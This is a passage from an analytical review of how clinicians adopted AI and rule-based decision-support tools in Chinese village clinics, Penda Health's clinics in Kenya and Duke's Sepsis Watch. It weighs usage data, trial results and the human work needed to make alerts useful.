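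Use seems to have depended at least as much on the patient as on the doctor's specialty. Every specialist in these clinics also had to qualify as a general doctor and see general patients, so the same surgeon could find the software useless for a cut hand and helpful for the next patient. One surgeon, who complained about the window and about a wrong dose, also said that the suggestions were "a huge help" in thinking of other possibilities, especially when a new patient had an uncommon disease.

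The functions clinicians praised most were often ones the designers had treated as extras. One physician used the search engine "very often" to look up side effects and instructions for medicines. Another looked through the similar cases to learn from them, even when no patient was in the room. The Thai nurses had similarly hoped to learn by comparing their readings with the software's. Several clinicians valued the warnings about drug interactions.

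Many doctors also checked their own diagnosis against the software's list and felt more confident when the two agreed. This quick check may catch a mistake when they disagree. But agreement is weaker evidence than it feels, because the software worked from the doctor's own notes. A doctor who suspects gastritis is likely to ask about the stomach and record the answers. If the doctor never asks about arm pain, the software can't take it into account.

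Most of these uses suited a three-minute visit because they took a few seconds or could wait until the patient had left. They also did not depend on which tests or medicines the clinic had. Looking up a drug was not always reliable, however. The surgeon who complained about a dose had followed the software's advice of one tablet a day of tamsulosin, a prostate medicine. Some patients with severe symptoms took two without asking and reported that it worked well. The surgeon checked the instructions in the pharmacy only after hearing this, and found that they allowed one or two.

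Whether a doctor discovered these functions was partly a matter of chance. Most of the clinicians had received very little training, and one physician said there had been "no training materials, nothing". A few did not know that the collection of similar cases existed. (In a Kenyan clinic chain, by contrast, use of a diagnostic assistant grew where managers supported it.)

### Why doctors liked software that they rarely used

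Despite their complaints, 18 of 20 participants said the software was already helping them with some of their work. Wang and colleagues interviewed 22 people, and it is not clear why the total here is 20. The paper also states both that clinicians rarely used the software and that many frequently checked their diagnoses against it.

These statements can both be true. A doctor who sees 75 patients a day and consults the software for one in 15 of them will use it five times a day. The doctor might call that often, while an observer who sees 70 patients treated without it would call it rare. Those five may also be the most difficult patients of the day, so the help could be very useful. On this reading, the clinicians liked the software as a reference to consult occasionally, and its rare use for diagnosis was no great failure in clinics where most patients did not need a diagnosis.

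But the clinicians may also have been polite. The heads of their clinics had helped to recruit them, a government agency had chosen the software, and it is easy to tell a visitor that AI has a bright future. Most of what they wanted from future AI was different from what they had. They asked for an assistant to take over routine work, and one physician suggested putting it in the lobby to ask patients the first questions and direct them to the right department.

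Both explanations probably hold to some degree, and the study has no numbers that could separate them. The researchers could have watched several hundred consultations in their 40 to 60 hours of observation, but they do not report how many involved the software. They also had no usage logs. A simple log would have made use look almost universal, because the window opened automatically with each patient's record. They would have needed to count how often doctors searched, clicked on suggestions and minimised the window.

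The researchers did not interview patients, so there is no direct evidence of how patients felt about a doctor typing while they talked, or whether a longer consultation would have annoyed the patient being seen as much as it annoyed those waiting.

### Chinese primary care since then

Decision support has spread widely since 2019. Yang reported in the newspaper *Health News* in 2024 that an AI assistant called Zhiyi had reached 1,702 township and community health centres and 17,000 village clinics in the eastern province of Anhui, and that 32,000 doctors were using it. Yang's examples are all successes. In one, a village doctor changed a prescription after a warning that the patient was allergic to penicillin. The totals do not measure how often doctors take the advice.

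The closest later fieldwork, also from Anhui, shows what happened when doctors had to use a second system on top of Zhiyi. For *Implementing multi-component intervention to reduce antibiotic prescribing in primary care*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 practitioners from township health centres, which are one level above village clinics. The practitioners were in a trial that gave them training, patient leaflets, a public letter of commitment, a support group and a decision-support website. The website summarised national guidelines and reminded doctors that most coughs and colds do not need antibiotics. It raised the same problem of time as Brilliant Doctor, although it was not an AI tool.

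The local authority required the practitioners to use Zhiyi and received the data they entered. The practitioners said that adding the website to a consultation doubled its length. The researchers had asked them to use it for every patient with a respiratory infection, but most tried it only a few times after the training. One practitioner noted down patients' details in the morning and entered them on a quiet afternoon. Another had a junior colleague enter them. Four entered only patients they had not given antibiotics, and one picked young patients who seemed likely to accept the advice.

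A usage log would have counted all of these entries as use. But advice that appears in the afternoon cannot change a prescription written that morning, and a doctor who enters only patients who were not prescribed antibiotics will never see a reminder that could have prevented an antibiotic prescription. The log could even make the website look very effective, since hardly anyone in it would have received an unnecessary antibiotic.

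The researchers then cut the guidance to a single page of paper. Most of the eight practitioners interviewed afterwards preferred the page, and they used it more often during consultations. One had earlier said that patients would think a doctor at a screen was playing on the computer. Zhang and colleagues report that the trial succeeded overall, but the leaflets, letter and training may well have contributed more than a website that doctors seldom opened. Members of the team that designed the package did the interviews, so the practitioners may have softened their criticism.

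Zhu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Practitioners' Acceptance and Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, surveyed hospital staff and medical students in Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu, one of China's poorer provinces, and received 166 usable answers. Their interviews showed that many staff barely knew such tools existed, though the researchers had expected to find distrust or fear of losing control. They concluded that hospitals and medical schools had neither acquired the software nor trained people in it. These were mostly large hospitals, so the result may not apply to village clinics, but it shows that low use can have a different cause from the one in Pinggu, where every clinic had the software.

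The state news agency's report *AI drives digital transformation in China's primary care* (Xinhua, 2026) describes newer tools that write the record automatically from the spoken consultation and show their prompts in the programs doctors already use. Speech input could remove much of the typing, which is why Wang and colleagues had recommended it. The idea was not new even then, since *Cognitive Computing-Based CDSS in Medical Practice*, a 2021 review, describes a similar function in software from the Chinese company iFLYTEK. Showing the prompts inside the doctor's usual program is unlikely to be enough, because Brilliant Doctor already did that in 2019.

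The government has set targets for AI in health care without waiting for better evidence. Its November 2025 directive covers everything from leading city hospitals to rural clinics, with targets to be met by the end of the decade, according to Caixin Global's *China unveils ambitious plan to weave AI into healthcare system* (2025). China has about 560,000 village clinics, according to Xinhua's *From barefoot to high-tech* (2026).

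Two ongoing studies should fill some of the gaps left by the work in Pinggu. In *Facilitators and barriers to implementing AI-assisted diagnostic systems in primary healthcare services*, Mu, Li and colleagues (2026) plan to interview frequent users, occasional users and non-users in Inner Mongolia, check their accounts against any available system logs, and survey at least 482 patients.

*AI-Assisted Village Doctors and Rural Primary Healthcare* (Lin and Yuan, 2026) describes a registered cluster-randomised trial in all 140 villages of a mountainous county in Guizhou province. Doctors in half the villages will get training and an AI health app made by Ant Group, and the others will continue as before. The researchers will use the app's logs, telephone patients to ask whether they recovered, and send actors to pose as patients unannounced. They will also contact doctors who rarely open the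 app, so use may be higher than in an ordinary rollout.

The clinicians in Pinggu had hoped that software would teach them about rare diseases, but feared that relying on it would erode their skills. Researchers will later take the app away from some of the doctors in the trial to see whether any improvement lasts. The trial was due to run from August 2026 to September 2028.

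## A language-model assistant in a Kenyan clinic chain

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has used two versions of a diagnostic assistant called AI Consult. Clinicians had to click a button to get advice from the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024. The second version, from January 2025, checks their notes automatically. Researchers studied both versions with usage logs, which the fieldwork in Pinggu lacked. The studies of the second version also had comparison groups.

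Penda opened in 2012 and treats more than 1,000 patients a day, around the clock. Most of them see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to consult. That leaves 10 to 12 minutes per patient, several times longer than doctors in rural China had. The clinics also have their own laboratories and pharmacies, so staff can act on more of the assistant's advice.

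AI Consult sends the visit record, without the patient's name or other identifying details, to one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models. The record may already include test results, a diagnosis and prescriptions, depending on how far the visit has got.

### Eight months with a button

Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) studied the button version in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. Researchers from PATH, a global health non-profit, ran the study with co-authors from Penda. They analysed the logs of all 258,106 visits between 1 February and 1 October 2024 and drew on interviews and group discussions with 42 staff.

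Clinicians used the tool in 56,050 visits, or 21.7% overall, but use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over the period. The software hardly changed, so the growth must have come mainly from the staff and their managers. Seven interviewees said they had at first doubted the tool or feared that it would replace them. Training, colleagues' support and experience with the tool changed their minds, and one clinician counted more than three training sessions. British GPs had one session with their AI stethoscopes, and their use fell. Without a comparison group, however, it is unclear how much of the growth in Kenya came from training and how much from habit.

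Clinicians could choose the kind of answer they wanted. Penda had added a summary of at most one paragraph after early users complained that the full answers were too long for a busy clinic. The summary accounted for 61% of all requests, a treatment plan for 23%, and the full answer, which usually included a teaching point, for 15%. Some clinicians preferred the full answer for difficult cases or for learning. A fourth option, which graded the clinician's notes, became available only in September and received 248 requests.

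Use also differed between clinics, although they all had the same employer, record system and software. According to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, use in July 2024 ranged from 29.3% of consultations at the Zimmerman clinic to 53.7% at Kawangware. By September, it ranged from 40.7% at Umoja 2 to 80.6% at Kangemi, and the gap between the highest and lowest clinics had grown from 24 percentage points to 40.

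To learn why adoption varied, Obong'o and colleagues chose eight clinics with high or low use and many or few patients, then picked staff from them at random. But they reported their findings for all the clinics together, so the interviews do not explain why Kangemi used the tool twice as much as Umoja 2. The number of patients may be part of the reason. Zimmerman, where use was also low, enrolled more patients than any other clinic in a later trial, but Umoja 2 enrolled fewer than half as many.

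(The total depends on what counts as a visit. The safety study puts use at 46.8% for July to September as a whole, and Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, say that the button version reached about 60% of visits. Obong’o and colleagues included dental, laboratory and pharmacy visits, in which staff hardly used it.)

### When a case looks familiar

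Obong’o and colleagues went through the visit with seven users and identified five decisions:

1. Whether to use the tool at all.
2. Which kind of answer to ask for.
3. Whether to follow the advice.
4. If the patient has had a test, whether to ask the tool about the result.
5. Whether to accept the tool's treatment plan or write a different one.

At the first step, clinicians often decided not to use the tool if the case looked familiar. Eighteen interviewees said they relied on it for many tasks, but ten used it only occasionally, often to confirm a decision, and six used it only for complex or unclear cases.

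Clinicians save time by not asking the assistant about familiar cases, and this is usually harmless. But a case may seem familiar because the clinician has missed something. Obong'o and colleagues call this overconfidence, and they conclude that a tool that clinicians must choose to consult will go unused in some visits where it would have helped.

The argument is convincing, but the study does not measure the problem, because the researchers did not check the notes of visits in which nobody clicked. There were other reasons not to click. The internet connection sometimes failed, and the tool occasionally recommended medicines that were not sold in Kenya. Nine interviewees thought the tool could lengthen the visit, though 13 said it saved them from walking to another room to ask a colleague.

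Better evidence came in 2025, when Penda ran the automatic version on the notes of clinicians who could not see its advice. In 45% to 50% of their visits, it would have given a red warning, its most serious kind, on at least one first check. Some of these warnings would have been wrong, and many of the cases would not have looked familiar. Even so, the software would evidently have flagged a lot in ordinary visits.

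### Why 99.5% approval means little

Clinicians could give each answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. If they had disliked every answer they left unrated, the approval rate across all answers would be 31%. It was surely higher, but a busy clinician who finds an answer useless may well close it without rating it. They were also rating their employer's new software on their employer's system, which may have made them more generous.

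A thumbs up also doesn't show that the answer was correct or that the clinician used it. For the safety study, a panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for the full answer. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in the notes because of it. The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the answers, about 15 times the share of ratings that were negative. (Penda's own quality team had found no unsafe answers in an audit of 100 visits, where the panel's rate would have predicted about eight.)

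Clinicians fully or partly followed 67 of the 115 harmful answers (58%), but acted on only about 22% of the advice that could have removed a risk. This difference more likely reflects what following the advice required than a preference for bad advice. When the researchers looked again at the answers with the most serious safety concerns, they found that in most of them the software had failed to correct something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "follow" such advice by doing nothing, but often has to change a plan to follow good advice.

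### From a button to a traffic light

Penda's quality team had also noticed that clinicians often ignored correct advice, so it redesigned the tool. The new version checks the record each time the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medicines. It then shows one of three colours:

- Green is a tick that means the software found no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell that means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
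- Red is a pop-up about a serious concern. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the plan as it is.

In one case, Njeri thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box appeared with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Since she thought it was a cold, she would have had little reason to click a button for advice. This is a single case from a user who likes the tool, and she finds its advice helpful only about half the time, though seldom wrong.

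Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the advice right. Korom and colleagues describe an early design that checked the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians waited after each entry in case a warning was coming. The software also gave too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history until Penda relaxed the threshold. Penda chose GPT-4o because it was faster than models that reason better about hard cases.

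The new version checks every visit, so how often it runs no longer shows whether clinicians are interested in it. Penda's managers instead tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that at least one part of the record still had a red warning when it was last checked. A visit could end this way because the clinician had not seen the warning, had not read it or disagreed with it.

### The 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI

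From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians who had it with 18,990 visits to 49 who did not. These add up to 39,579, but the total in the paper's summary is 39,849, apparently a slip. OpenAI funded the study, supplied the model and took part in the analysis, and several authors work for OpenAI or Penda.

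A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, judged the notes of 5,666 visits. OpenAI had selected the physicians, but they did not know that the study was about an AI tool or which clinicians had it. The main results cover the period from 1 March, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the software. Korom and colleagues report how much errors fell and how many visits it took to avoid one error, which together give the approximate error rates.

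| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% |

Clinicians with the tool made about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. That is a large effect for software that costs a few cents per patient, although the panel still found treatment errors in about half of these clinicians' visits.

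When two physicians on the panel judged the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance. Such disagreement affects both groups alike, so it is more likely to hide a difference between them than to create one.

A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and by the end those who had it wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. If a clinician examined a patient's chest but recorded it only when prompted, they would look careless without the tool even though the care was the same. This probably explains some of the large fall in history errors. It explains less of the fall in wrong prescriptions, since clinicians record prescriptions with or without the tool.

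Patients' reports of recovery did not differ clearly between the two groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. Only about 39% of patients answered the question. Patients may also be poor judges of treatment. Those who had received an unsuitable medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere, presumably because they had been given some treatment.

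### What changed when managers stepped in

In the first weeks, clinicians who could see the red warnings ended 35% to 40% of visits with one still active, about the same share as clinicians whose warnings were hidden. Penda's managers reviewed the red warnings, found most of them sound and decided to press staff to act on them.

From March, a respected colleague at each clinic coached the others every week, and branch managers explained why the tool mattered. Penda sent clinicians their left-in-red rates and their decile among their peers. Many were surprised by where they ranked. Penda also praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well, and presented real cases in which a warning had improved a patient's care.

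Penda's coaches also changed the workflow. Some clinicians had been writing up visits afterwards, so a patient might already have collected the medicine when the warning appeared. The software in Anhui was useless for the same reason to practitioners who entered their morning patients in the afternoon. The coaches told staff to type during the visit and to wait for the check before sending the patient on.

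The share of visits left in red then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool also seem to have learned from the warnings. The share of their visits that triggered a red warning on a first check fell from about 45% at the start to 35% by the end, while it changed little in the other group. The coaching did not work equally well for everyone. The tenth of clinicians who were best at clearing red warnings went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none, but those who left the most visits in red got worse again towards the end.

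Acting on warnings took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At those lengths, a clinician seeing patients back to back for eight hours would see about 29 with the tool instead of 37.

### Software, coaching or monitoring

The clinicians with AI Consult also had the coaching and the rankings, while the others had none of the three. Because Penda assigned clinicians at random, the study is good evidence that the whole package reduced errors in the notes, but much weaker evidence about which part did so.

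The month before the coaching began comes closest to testing the software alone. The table shows how much errors fell in that month and afterwards, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Type of error | First month | With coaching and rankings |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
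| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

At face value, the software alone reduced history errors by about half as much as it later did with active management, diagnostic errors by two-fifths as much and treatment errors by a third as much. Korom and colleagues conclude that active management made the tool significantly more effective. A rough calculation from their confidence intervals supports this only for history errors (p ≈ 0.04). The differences between the periods for treatment and diagnosis could more easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07 and 0.18), and the difference for tests went the other way.

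The software also improved in the meantime. During the first month, answers slowed as more clinicians used the tool, and Penda's engineers had to rework it to respond in under three seconds. Red warnings did not appear reliably at first. One infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the software produced several red warnings recommending oxygen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Penda was also still adjusting the prompts, and clinicians were getting used to the tool. The first month's results therefore probably understate what the finished software could do without coaching.

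The fall in visits that ended in red is stronger evidence that management had an effect, because it was large and the other group showed no such fall. But Penda ranked its staff on this number, and a clinician can clear a red warning either by treating the patient differently or by adding a sentence to the notes. The panel also found fewer prescriptions of the wrong medicine, which suggests that clinicians did more than edit their notes. The colours matched the panel's view of treatment, with errors in 68% of visits that ended in red, 54% in yellow and 34% in green. For tests, however, the colour was unrelated to the error rate, so a clinician could clear red warnings about tests, and improve their ranking, without ordering better tests.

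Coaching and monitoring began together, so their separate effects are unknown. Penda could have tested them separately fairly easily, because the software was already calculating left-in-red rates for clinicians who could not see its warnings. Penda could have sent some of these clinicians their rates, or coached them, without switching the warnings on.

Penda had also changed how its staff worked before. In 2019 and 2020, it introduced simple rule-based reminders along with other quality measures, and adherence to guidelines for some common conditions rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. A company that can do this without AI may get more out of an AI tool than most clinics would. OpenAI presents the study as a way to close the gap between what models can do and how people use them. The evidence fits that view, but the view is also convenient for a company that sells models, because it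 places the remaining problem outside the model.

The most reasonable reading is that the software found the problems and management got more clinicians to deal with them. The warnings gave the coaches much of their material, and the coaching led clinicians to act on many warnings they would otherwise have ignored.

### A trial with patient outcomes

On 22 April 2025, four days after that study ended, a cluster-randomised trial began at all 16 clinics to test whether patients did better with the assistant. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the automatic version and analysed data from 9,347 of their patients. Each officer's patients formed one cluster.

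The Gates Foundation paid for the trial and PATH sponsored it. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. Agweyu and colleagues report that OpenAI had no part in the trial.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned trip to hospital, a missed diagnosis or death. It happened to 102 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not show a benefit.

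The raw figures slightly favour the group without the tool, while the adjusted figure favours the tool, probably because the clinics contributed very unequally to the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic, for instance, contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw totals partly reflect which clinics the patients attended, not just whether the tool was used. The "23% decrease" in treatment failures reported by Michigan Public is a decrease in the adjusted odds, not in the number of patients whose treatment failed.

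The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians were free to ignore, in clinics where most patients recover anyway. The result makes a very large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

As in the earlier study, the notes were better with the tool. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in visits with the tool. But the researchers found no clear difference in the specific actions they examined, which were antibiotics for fever, unnecessary malaria drugs, treatment of high blood pressure and referral of malnourished children. Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the model's cost of 4 cents.

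This trial is also relevant to the question about coaching, because the researchers added no incentives to use the tool. The panel examined 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably give better advice, but the quality of the advice was evidently not the main reason clinicians did not follow it.

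The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time seen in the earlier study had almost disappeared. Without anyone ranking them, clinicians may have spent less effort on the warnings. The two studies may also have measured time differently.

The earlier rollout may have made the trial's two groups more alike. If the trial assigned clinicians without regard to who had just used the tool, about half of the group without it had been using it until the week before, and they may have kept good habits they had picked up from it.

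Bilal Mateen, a co-author and PATH's chief AI officer, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers decided not to extend their trial. Penda could in principle reach that number through its routine follow-up calls. In the 2025 study, about 15,000 patients responded to these calls in eleven weeks. At that rate, reaching 139,000 would take about two years.

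## Hospital alerts for sepsis and kidney injury, and the staff who make them work

At Penda Health, clinicians saw the software's warnings about their own patients. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina instead had nurses relay warnings from Sepsis Watch, a tool that looks for sepsis in the emergency department. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital watched the software on a tablet and telephoned the emergency doctor, who never saw the screen. This spared doctors another pop-up but gave the nurses a delicate job that the designers had only partly planned.

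Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. Early treatment can save the patient, but no single test confirms the condition, and experts who review the same case often disagree. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that about one in five patients admitted to Duke's hospital develop sepsis and that about one in ten of those die there.

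### From a risk score to a phone call

The Duke team developed a deep-learning model from the records of 42,000 hospital stays, including vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and earlier illnesses. Nurses began using it in November 2018. The planned workflow had five steps:

1. Every hour, the model estimates how likely each emergency patient is to meet Duke's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. Every five minutes, a separate program checks which patients already meet them.
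2. The app shows each patient as a coloured card: black for those who meet the criteria, and red, orange or yellow for high, medium or low risk.
3. The nurse phones the emergency doctor about every patient with a black or red card.
4. The doctor decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis, and the nurse moves the card to the matching list.
5. If the doctor decides on treatment, the nurse checks that staff complete the recommended tests and treatments on time, some within three hours and others within six.

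A red card meant a risk score above 60%, but its positive predictive value was only 20%. A doctor who mistook the score for the patient's actual chance of developing sepsis would soon feel misled. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, by Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, reports that on an average day before the launch, about 14 patients met the criteria and about 7 were at high risk. Only one or two of those seven would be likely to develop sepsis.

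By the same figures, deep learning accounted for only about a third of the patients nurses had to phone about. The other two-thirds had black cards, which depend on fixed criteria that an ordinary program can check.

### Why nurses got the job

A previous warning system at Duke put its alerts directly into the patient's record. It issued more than 100 alerts a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) gives 63.4%, perhaps because it counts only alerts dismissed by the patient's own nurse. Patients did no better with the system than without it, so the new team wanted someone to screen the alerts before they reached a doctor.

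Emergency doctors had no time to watch another app. Rapid response nurses, who help when a patient anywhere in the hospital suddenly gets worse, already spent much of their time monitoring patients and were familiar with sepsis from intensive care. The team trained the nurses in person but told the doctors about the tool mainly at meetings and by email. The team also made clear that the nurses could not diagnose or treat sepsis on their own.

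Duke's clinicians also believed that most failures in treating sepsis came from poor follow-up, not from failing to notice it. Figures from the six months before the launch fit that view. Of 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department, 90% had a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) within three hours, and 77% had a test for lactate (a sign of how badly the body is coping). But only 62% received antibiotics in that time, and only 51% had all three. A nurse calling to check that each step was done could improve those numbers even if the model's predictions were useless.

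### The work that was not in the plan

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish followed the project for two years. The fieldwork consisted of 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators and more than 30 hours of observation. Outside foundations paid for the work, but Duke's developers had asked for Elish's help and Elish co-wrote a paper with them, so this was not a complete outsider's view. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) adds interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors from January to April 2019. Four of the 15 had helped to develop the tool.

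Elish and Watkins's main finding in *Repairing Innovation* is that the nurses did a great deal of "repair work". A new tool upsets habits and relationships that people depend on, such as who may tell whom what to do. Repair work means mending these so that people can use the tool and still get on with one another. It does not have to restore the old arrangement. At Duke, for example, nurses kept phoning doctors but found ways to make the calls acceptable.

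The main problem was the chain of command. Doctors normally direct nurses, but these nurses were phoning senior doctors in another department, most of whom they did not know, to suggest that a patient might need treatment. One nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" (Hao, 2020, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*). Some doctors asked the nurses who they were and whether the call was about a lawsuit. Unlike the Thai nurses, who had hoped that AI results would support their own readings in front of doctors, the Duke nurses had to pass on a warning about a patient they had never seen.

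They avoided calling just before a shift change and often grouped several patients from one part of the department into a single call. Some opened by asking how the doctor was or whether it was a good time. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes this as a way to gauge the doctor's mood.

Before calling the doctor, nurses also read through the patient's ordinary record, which the designers had not asked them to do. They could then mention, for example, the patient's cough and the tests the doctor had already ordered. One nurse explained that this showed the doctor the call was "not like, a cold call". Reading the record also gave nurses a chance to notice when an alert made little sense.

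The wording mattered too. The same nurse ended by asking, "Are you thinking sepsis?", which left the diagnosis to the doctor. Another said that if a doctor was not worried about sepsis, "I don't try to argue with them." That nurse reasoned, fairly, that the doctor could see the patient while the nurse could see only a screen.

Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue such work. But the nurses Sandhu interviewed took pride in the role, and one preferred it to lifting and cleaning patients on the ward. They also rated the tool's accuracy more highly than the doctors did, perhaps partly because the project team sent them data on its successes. Several doctors wanted similar feedback, especially about patients whose sepsis they had missed and the tool had detected.

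### Answering for a score

Doctors often asked why the software had flagged a patient, but the nurses could not tell them because the model's output comes without an explanation. Dina Sarro, who helped to lead the nursing team, said in Simonite (2020), *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." Partly for this reason, nurses read the patient's record first. They could then at least point to a fever or a rising heart rate, although nobody knew whether the model had given these much weight.

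The developers at Duke had reasonable grounds for making explanations a low priority. Doctors use many laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work, sepsis is not fully understood, and the recommended treatment is much the same whatever the cause. The team also tested the model on local patients and gave clinicians a one-page sheet on its uses and limits. But doctors do not usually question the person who phones through a surprising laboratory result, whereas the nurse at Duke had to persuade a doctor to reconsider a patient. The model's good test results did little to explain why it had flagged that particular patient.

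Staff formed their own theories about the software. One nurse believed that it searched the record for keywords, which it does not. One doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. The doctor's theory is more dangerous because someone who believes it has little reason to question an alert. Mark Sendak, one of the project's leaders, told Simonite that the findings were more concerning than expected, and the team changed its training and documentation.

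One doctor suspected that the model gave blood cultures heavy weight, because a call seemed to come an hour after every order for one. The doctor was largely right, as the model updated every hour and its developers had deliberately included doctors' orders and treatments among its inputs. An order for a blood culture suggests that the doctor already suspects an infection, so it helps the model predict sepsis but makes the alert less useful to that doctor. Still, the doctor admitted to having been "thinking about infection" without being worried enough to start full treatment. In such a case, a call could change what happens even if it contained no new information.

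### What the careful calls cost

The repair work took time, and sepsis often developed soon after patients arrived. Before Sepsis Watch launched, half of the patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department met the criteria within 1.9 hours of arriving, and a quarter did so within 50 minutes. One nurse said that reaching a busy doctor could take an hour or two. Nurses also delayed some calls until more test results came in, because they felt uneasy about raising a patient's case with so little information. The model could make useful predictions in a patient's first hour, but after a delay of an hour or two, the patient might already have met the criteria for sepsis.

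Hao reports that the nurses settled on one call a day about several high-risk patients. If they had followed that strictly, a doctor might not have heard about a patient flagged just after the call for nearly 24 hours, although the forecast covered only four. Sandhu's account, in which nurses grouped calls by area and avoided shift changes, fits better with a tool that people found useful.

Doctors had mixed feelings about the calls. They said phone calls got their attention at once, while they tended to ignore pop-ups. But one described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow", particularly when it told the doctor nothing new. Several thought the tool would be more useful to junior doctors or in hospitals with fewer resources. Even so, doctors said it had made them more alert to sepsis, and one imagined the nurses upstairs "looking down on me".

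The team later stopped requiring nurses to phone about a black or red card if the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. When a patient was waiting for antibiotics that a doctor had already ordered, the nurses phoned the patient's bedside nurse directly instead of going through the nurse who managed arrivals. As in Thailand, the team changed the protocol after seeing how it worked in practice, without needing to change the model.

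### Whether patients did better

The Sepsis Watch team planned to compare patients before and after the launch. The main measure was how often staff completed the recommended treatment on time. Other measures included deaths, admissions to intensive care and length of stay. The researchers decided against a randomised design, partly because a small group of trained nurses would have carried their new habits to the comparison patients. Duke University's registry entry, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists the study as completed.

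The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built the tool, says Duke has doubled its performance on a three-hour measure of sepsis treatment. The institute may be using the federal measure, which hospitals calculate from a sample of records, because 51% of patients already had all three items on time before the launch, and that share could not have doubled. Hao reports a dramatic fall in deaths but describes the evidence for the tool's success as anecdotal.

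A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from that of everything else that changed, including weekly reports on treatment times and much more attention to sepsis from senior staff. It also cannot separate the model's effect from that of the nurses. The repair work may have been essential, as Elish and Watkins argue, but Duke had no comparison hospital that used the same software without the nurses. Two English hospitals come closer to that comparison.

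### A kidney alert in two English hospitals

Acute kidney injury, or sudden damage to the kidneys, affects up to 15% of people admitted to hospital in England. It can be fatal, and many staff outside kidney medicine know little about it. In 2015 the National Health Service required all acute hospitals to introduce an electronic alert for it.

The alert software is rule-based. It compares a patient's creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail, with an earlier measurement. If the rise passes a fixed threshold, the software reports a stage one, two or three kidney injury. Differences in how the two hospitals used the alert therefore cannot come from machine learning or a score that nobody could explain.

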